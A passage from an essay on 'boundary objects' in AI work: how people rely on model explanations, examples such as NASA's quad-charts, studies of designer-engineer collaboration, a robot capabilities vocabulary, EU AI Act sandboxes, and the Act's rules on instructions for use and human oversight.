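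On logic questions, however, explanations improved people's scores. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and chose questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on 60 per cent of them. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI itself. The effect was large, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.70, on a scale where 0 means two groups score equally and 1 means everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. The explanations helped people accept the AI's correct answers and correct its wrong ones. People who read them corrected 47.5 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answers.

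The difference between the tasks may come from how easily a reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare each step with the text of the question. With the puzzle, the reader has to turn a sentence about shapes back into shapes. If this is right, the explanation works as an argument that people can check, and it doesn't matter much whether it describes how the model reached its answer. However, there were only 20 people in each group, and even with the best explanations they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

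Sources may also help, because they give the reader something to consult that the model did not write. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises experiments from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which found that explanations can make people rely on a model more, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers.

### One reader or several

Most people in these experiments read an explanation by themselves, made a decision and moved on. An explanation used this way is only a message to one reader, like the radiographer's confidence score, so it fails the short test for boundary objects.

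Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too irregular. This explanation could become a boundary object if the bank saved it under the application number and nobody rewrote it. The applicant could use it to decide what to change before applying again. The loan officer could check it against the applicant's payslips, and a compliance officer could compare it with several hundred others to look for unlawful grounds. Each would add details for their own purposes and return to the saved text when they disagreed. As with the incident ticket, the lasting boundary object would be the bank's practice of keeping such texts rather than any single text.

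The explanation would not qualify as a boundary object if the model wrote a new one for each person who asked, because the applicant and the officer might receive different reasons, as the two departments did from the shop's chatbot. The same problem arises if developers read the chain of thought while the loan officer sees only the final answer. Given Young's findings, the bank should not assume that the two texts mention the same influences.

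The short test does not require an explanation to be faithful. Ferrier's map of the brain came from a monkey and was still useful to clinicians and physiologists, but a surgeon could correct it by studying human brains. An unfaithful explanation is harder to correct because it may contain no trace of the real cause. If the explanation is about income but the applicant's postcode led to the refusal, he might spend a year finding steadier work and be refused again. The compliance officer would find several hundred reasonable explanations about income. She would learn more by changing the postcode on some of the saved applications and running them through the model again.

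## Designing boundary objects for AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether boundary objects can be created deliberately. Star and Griesemer held that nobody engineered the ones at the museum, which emerged as people worked together. If that is true everywhere, the bank could save and number every explanation its model writes and tell applicants, loan officers and compliance officers to use them, but it could not make them boundary objects by doing so. Other researchers have set out to design boundary objects, and several of their recent attempts are for AI systems.

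### Declared shared and actually shared

People may not rely on an object just because someone made it for them to share. In *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, Levina and Vaast draw on two field studies to distinguish "designated" boundary objects, which somebody has declared to be shared, from boundary objects "in use", which people in different groups find useful in their own work and recognise as the same thing. In their account, groups have to create a joint field of practice, an activity that members of both take part in. To do that, people on each side change part of their own work to suit the other's interests.

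The worm biologists said they liked their shared system, but it never got beyond the first stage. The bank's numbered explanations would also start out as designated objects. They would come into use if, for example, loan officers began noting on the saved text which payslips they had checked, because they knew compliance officers looked for these notes, and if compliance officers stopped asking for a separate report.

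Star and Griesemer can therefore be right that boundary objects emerge, even when someone deliberately designed the form. A designer can supply a good candidate, but whether it becomes a boundary object depends on other people coming to rely on it. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a page of the online guide to the concept, suggests that engineering boundary objects is difficult partly because it draws attention to the objects and away from the processes that produce them. The best evidence for a design is how people use it in the months after the designers leave, but most design studies end before then.

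### A one-page chart at NASA

In *Boundary Objects in Design*, Bergman, Lyytinen and Mark (2007) did observe boundary objects in use. They followed the New Millennium Program at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which tests new technologies in space because planners of science missions are reluctant to depend on untried ones. In each selection round, the programme considered 80 to 100 technologies, including solar sails and software for controlling spacecraft autonomously. It could afford to test one to three of them, at an estimated cost of $50 million.

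Bergman and colleagues studied four rounds over a year and a half. They spent five months as participant observers, conducted 46 interviews, sat in on group meetings, and compared the official procedure with what people did. They found three social worlds with unequal power. Technical specialists had the least, project managers had more, and NASA administrators, who could start or end a project, had the most.

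Pages called quad-charts went from one group to the next. Each had four parts: a picture of the technology, a description with its uses and likely cost, a list of requirements, and a development roadmap. One technologist told the researchers that the programme had taken "8 years to get them right".

The programme's technologists drew up a chart for each idea. Other specialists, representing future missions, compared the charts with their missions' needs, bargained with one another and rated the ideas. Managers then rated the same ideas on cost, technical maturity and how to get the equipment into space, and the weakest ones dropped out. Finally, the administrators looked for technologies that would help the most missions. They usually kept three to six, and the programme invited companies, universities and government laboratories to submit proposals for them. The groups never had to agree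 on what made an idea good, because each could apply its own criteria to the same chart.

Bergman and colleagues consider Star and Griesemer's definition too passive for design work, where an object also has to move a project forward. From earlier research, they derived four features that a design boundary object needs, and used the charts to illustrate them:

- **Shared representation.** Every group can understand the object. An administrator could compare ideas using the charts without reading an engineering report on each.
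- **Transformation of knowledge.** The object helps people turn something vague into something definite. The charts took the programme from general needs to a few ideas specific enough to invite bids on.
- **Mobilisation.** The object brings in people and resources. Once the specialists had rated a chart, the managers had to review it.
- **Legitimation.** The groups accept the content as valid and properly authorised. A chart gained standing with each group that approved it.

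A designer can work on the first two features by editing the object itself, for example by removing jargon or adding a cost range. The other two depend largely on who backs the object. A quad-chart could bring in managers because NASA used quad-charts to make decisions. Copying the layout would not provide that authority, and managers would probably not have read the same page from an outsider.

The study is good evidence of how people used the charts, but weaker evidence that the four features cause success. Bergman and colleagues concentrated on the charts and project plans because both were crucial to a design's progress, and did not compare them with similar objects that failed. The eight years of adjustment also suggest that a boundary object can be both designed and emergent, since somebody drew the first chart and people kept correcting the form as they used it.

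### Leaky abstractions

AI teams also find it hard to specify how a model will behave before they build it. In ordinary software development, designers decide what users will see and do, and engineers build it. Neither group needs to know much about the other's work, an arrangement called separation of concerns.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, studied what happens to this arrangement when the product contains AI. They collected 280 recommendations from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and merged similar ones, leaving 249. The recommendations covered what teams should achieve, such as data labels that make sense to users, but not how designers and engineers should work together to achieve it. The researchers then interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations for about an hour each.

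Finished documents caused trouble both when designers gave them to engineers and when AI teams gave them to designers. One engineer described receiving a detailed design and thinking "This is garbage", because it did not reflect how anyone would build the system. At another company, the AI team gave a designer a complete scheme for tagging media content and asked her to find a place for it in a voice assistant. The tags suited the team's purposes but meant little to users, and the designer had to work backwards from them.

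The more successful teams shared rougher material that exposed details the other side would not normally see. Subramonyam and colleagues call this material **leaky abstractions**, borrowing a programmers' term for a simplified view that lets some of the hidden workings show through. For example, a data scientist wrote out a model's equations for a designer who was making a mock-up to explain food recommendations to users, and showed her how the model weighted a person's past orders. Elsewhere, an engineer annotated sketches of the screens with what the software would be doing at each point.

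Another team began with a designer's list of ten facial expressions that a model should recognise. Tests showed that the model would perform badly on three of them but could recognise two others that were not on the list. The engineers told the designer to cut the three and offered her the other two. Both sides could still change the list. If the designer had handed over a final specification, the engineers might have spent months on the three difficult expressions without mentioning the two easy ones.

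The people working with the museum needed to share only a few facts about each animal, but the designer needed to know something about the model's errors, because those errors affected what she could offer users. A boundary object for an AI system may therefore have to include more detail from each side than a bobcat's label did.

The interviews also support the view that boundary objects emerge from work, since people often improvised these representations when the official process was inadequate. Subramonyam and colleagues call them boundary negotiating artefacts because the teams were still working out where one job ended and the other began. No operators were interviewed, although some interviewees described showing a model's rules to experts in the field. Subramonyam and colleagues relied on interviewees' accounts of their work and did not observe it. The study also predates the spread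 of chatbots, so it is an unreliable guide to how teams build products today.

### Raising the common denominator

Another way to narrow the gap between specialists is to teach one side more about the other's work. Rahlmeier and Hopf (2024), in *Bridging Fields of Practice*, found data scientists doing this in six projects, including one to forecast revenue and one to forward customers' messages to the right department. They interviewed 14 people in early 2023, including at least one data scientist and one colleague from another field from each project.

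The interviews produced more than 80 candidates for boundary objects. Rahlmeier and Hopf removed anything that only one person used, that people could not adapt, or that was simply a tool for collaborating. The remaining 54 fell into six types:

| Type | Main use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agreeing on the problem | Requirements document |
| Upskilling | Teaching others about one's own field | Guide to interpreting results |
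| Temporary | Working through a difficulty together | Sketch |
| Collaboration | Bringing in other people's expertise | Dashboard |
| Outcome | Delivering the result | Final analysis |
| Infrastructure | Keeping track of the project | Roadmap |

The upskilling objects are the most interesting because they depart from the museum study. Star and Griesemer had listed the lowest common denominator as one way to satisfy several groups: ask of each only the minimum that all could accept. The data scientists found it hard to simplify a complicated model that far and still explain its risks, so they trained their colleagues with slides and guides, which raised the level of understanding that everyone could share. One manager said of the training, "If people do not understand it, they will not use it."

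The guide worked at least partly, according to a data scientist who said a business department had begun bringing its own requests to the data team. But the training went mostly in one direction. Business staff learned to think about data, much as Fujimura's cancer researchers learned to work with DNA, while Rahlmeier and Hopf report less about data scientists learning the business. A guide that teaches everyone one group's way of thinking can help them cooperate, but it also moves them closer to consensus on that group's terms.

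One of the projects used sensor data to adjust the settings of a production process. For that project, Rahlmeier and Hopf interviewed the managing director and a data scientist, but nobody who ran the machines. For all 54 objects, they relied on interviews and did not observe the objects in use. They acknowledge that the sample probably favours projects that went well, because a data scientist could join the study only if a colleague was willing to join too.

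### A vocabulary for robots

People who will work beside a machine have more reason than most to want a say in its design. In *Robotic capabilities framework*, Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025) aimed to give such workers and robot engineers a common vocabulary. Their project involves an aviation organisation that is considering robots for heavy jobs such as disassembling and reassembling equipment. Workers know these jobs well but may know little about robots.

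The framework groups nine possible robot abilities into three layers. The analysis layer covers sensing, reasoning and changing behaviour. The planning layer covers handling goals, learning and making decisions. The interacting layer covers moving, communicating and manipulating objects. People start from a task and use the list to discuss which parts a robot could do and which should stay with a person.

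Engineers, designers and other practitioners developed it over about four months, through two focus groups and many individual conversations. They disagreed even about its title. The engineers preferred "technological possibilities", since a robot does not necessarily have every feature that engineers could build into one. The designers wanted "capabilities", partly because workers could compare a robot's capabilities with their own, and the group chose that term.

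Three robotics experts then independently used the framework to describe four commercial robots. They agreed on much of the general picture, for instance that the robots generally did not learn while in use, but disagreed about where some categories began. Stretch, a warehouse robot, chooses which box to pick up next. One expert counted this as making a decision, another recorded that the robot made no decisions, and the third called its decision-making "low-level".

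The word "move" caused a stranger disagreement. ANYmal is a four-legged robot that walks around inspecting equipment. Two experts recorded that it could move, but the third wrote "Unclear but probably not", apparently taking the word to mean movement used to interact with people. Ianniello and colleagues regard such differences as productive ambiguity because they expose hidden assumptions. That may be true when the experts can meet and compare answers, but a mechanic who received only the third expert's sheet could conclude that the robot would stay in place. In Star and Griesemer's terms, the word is plastic enough but not robust enough. Ianniello and colleagues accept that the categories need short prompts to clarify their scope.

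They also tried the framework with 35 students on a course in human-robot interaction, most of whom had no technical training in robotics. After a 15-minute introduction, the students had 45 minutes to describe a robot for a workplace. One group invented a machine to help nurses in a children's hospital prepare doses of breast milk. It was meant to measure the added nutrients, report errors and alert the nurse when its supplies needed refilling. All the groups finished in time and could use the vocabulary, which is good evidence that beginners find it easy to learn.

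The session with students does not show that the framework helps workers influence a design. Ianniello and colleagues write that they had not yet involved workers in defining the capabilities, and that they could not show that the students' ideas were better than they would have been without the framework. They report no use of the framework after the session. A nurse might have immediately asked who cleans the milk machine during a night shift, and whether the nine capabilities cover that question.

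### A tool for regulatory sandboxes

Regulators and AI companies face a similar problem with vocabulary. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision and receives guidance on the law. The company may not know how to turn a legal requirement into a test, and the authority may not know what the test results mean.

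*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes software built for the companies, technical experts and authorities in these sandboxes. A company fills in a form about its system, including its purpose, intended users and arrangements for human oversight. The experts choose tests and checklists from a catalogue. Everyone can view and comment on the results in a dashboard, and the software then produces a report.

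People need to discuss the results because whether a score is good enough depends on how the system will be used. Landa-Oregi and colleagues give the example of a program that detects objects with 99 per cent accuracy, which might be acceptable in a security camera that sends alerts, but not in a car that has to detect pedestrians. A technical expert can measure the accuracy, but needs other people's knowledge to decide whether it is high enough.

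The software changed over three rounds of design:

1. The team described the idea to ten people at a technology conference. Only the technical people really understood it, so the team planned a simpler way for regulators to see the results.
2. It showed a working prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. They found it too focused on technical tests, which some lower-risk systems would not need. The team added checklists and the form for describing a system.
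3. It presented the new version to 30 people in a conference session and demonstrated it to another 40 individually. Both technical and non-technical people received it well.

The rounds show why a designer should involve every group early, since engineers alone would probably not have noticed that the first version was hard to follow. But people can like a demonstration without going on to rely on the tool. The team based its findings on its own notes from these sessions, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing quotations or case details. Landa-Oregi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet used the software over time in a working sandbox, so their claim that it reduces the knowledge gap between the groups is a hypothesis.

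The three groups did not include operators. A company can describe its human-oversight arrangements on the form, an expert can select a checklist for them, and an authority can comment on the result without any of them consulting the people who will oversee the system.

### Documents that the law requires

Two other parts of the AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, concern human operators more directly. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It uses "operator" for both, so it describes the person at the screen as someone the deployer has assigned to human oversight.

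Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the measures used to assess it, and the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs;
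- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret its output;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first assessment;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources and maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

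The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must describe the measure in the instructions required by Article 13, so the deployer receives much of what Article 14 requires in writing.

Several groups will need that text for different work. At the bank, a purchasing manager could use it to compare products, and a department head could turn it into a standard operating procedure. A loan officer needs to know when to override the model. The provider's engineers need a record of the uses they tested the system for. An authority can check the instructions because they are part of the system's technical documentation. If these people keep returning to the same text, it will pass the short test for a boundary object.

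For now, the instructions are only a designated boundary object. Amendments postponed the duties in 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the bank's loan model, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. There can't yet be evidence of how people use instructions written under a binding duty.

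A document with the required contents can satisfy an authority but do little to help an operator. Article 13 requires an accuracy figure and the measure behind it, but does not prescribe one measure for every system. The provider of a sepsis program could correctly and clearly state its accuracy per hospital stay, and a nurse would still not know how many false alerts to expect on a shift.

The instructions are also addressed to the deployer, usually an organisation. The deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not require the provider to write the instructions with those people or test drafts on them. A hospital's instructions consisting only of "telephone the physician" would leave out the reading that the nurses at Duke did before each call. A sandbox would be a good place to find such gaps, because an authority could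 ask a company to give its draft instructions to a few nurses or loan officers and watch what they do.

### Who chooses the form

The operators' absence illustrates Isto Huvila's broader criticism that making a boundary object always expresses some group's hegemony, or dominance. Somebody decides what a document will contain, and everyone who later relies on it works within that decision.

Chris Kimble, Corinne Grenier and Karine Goglio-Primard drew attention to the motives of the people who choose a boundary object. Suppose a hospital manager wants to spend less on answering alarms. She could propose a weekly chart of false alarms for discussion, or a chart of patients whom the program missed. Both would be accurate, and nurses, physicians and developers could use either. But the first would make raising the alarm threshold seem sensible, while the second would make it seem dangerous, so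 her choice could influence the decision before the discussion began.

A possible answer comes from Star and Griesemer's 1989 contrast, quoted in the guide *Boundary Objects*, between boundary objects and representations that one group imposes on the others. On this account, something is a boundary object only as long as it lets each group pursue its own concerns.

That answer risks being true only by definition, because its defenders can say that any object that silences a group was never a boundary object. It is more useful to ask whether a particular object left people with interests and choices of their own. The NASA quad-charts are the best case to test because researchers watched people use them.

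Some of the evidence supports Huvila's argument. The charts suited the people who made the decisions, and one manager said they supplied the information managers needed for their ratings. A specialist who disliked the format had no obvious alternative within the programme, and the administrators could overrule everyone below them. The statement that the charts had taken eight years to get right came from a technologist, and the study does not establish how much the other groups contributed to the changes.

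The specialists who represented future missions still had a say despite the charts. They met to discuss the charts, found out what the other missions needed, and made deals to support one another's choices. They could judge an idea by its value to their missions even though the managers cared more about cost. Many of them did not get the technology they wanted, mainly because the programme could test no more than three, and a different chart would not have changed that.

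The 1989 contrast therefore holds up reasonably well for the groups that took part. Huvila is right that the form reflected an unequal distribution of power, but his claim that shared forms always express hegemony is too broad to distinguish a quad-chart, which the specialists could bargain over, from the weights and measures that a colonial government enforced. His claim is more useful as a reason to find out who can change the form.

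The contrast is less useful to people who took no part in the design discussions. The people who would operate the spacecraft were not among the groups that chose the technologies. Bergman and colleagues recognise two kinds of power in design, the right to make decisions and control over resources. They describe a person with neither as "simply an interested observer", whatever position that person holds. The mechanic in the aviation project and the loan officer at the bank could both fit this description. A team can produce a clear and popular document without noticing that such people are absent, so their exclusion need not be deliberate.

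Inviting operators to a design session would help but would not by itself give them either kind of power. A bank could give its loan officers that power by letting them send instructions back to the provider until they can carry out every step, and by paying for the hours they spend testing them. Duke's monthly meetings were a smaller step that let clinicians take complaints to the developers.
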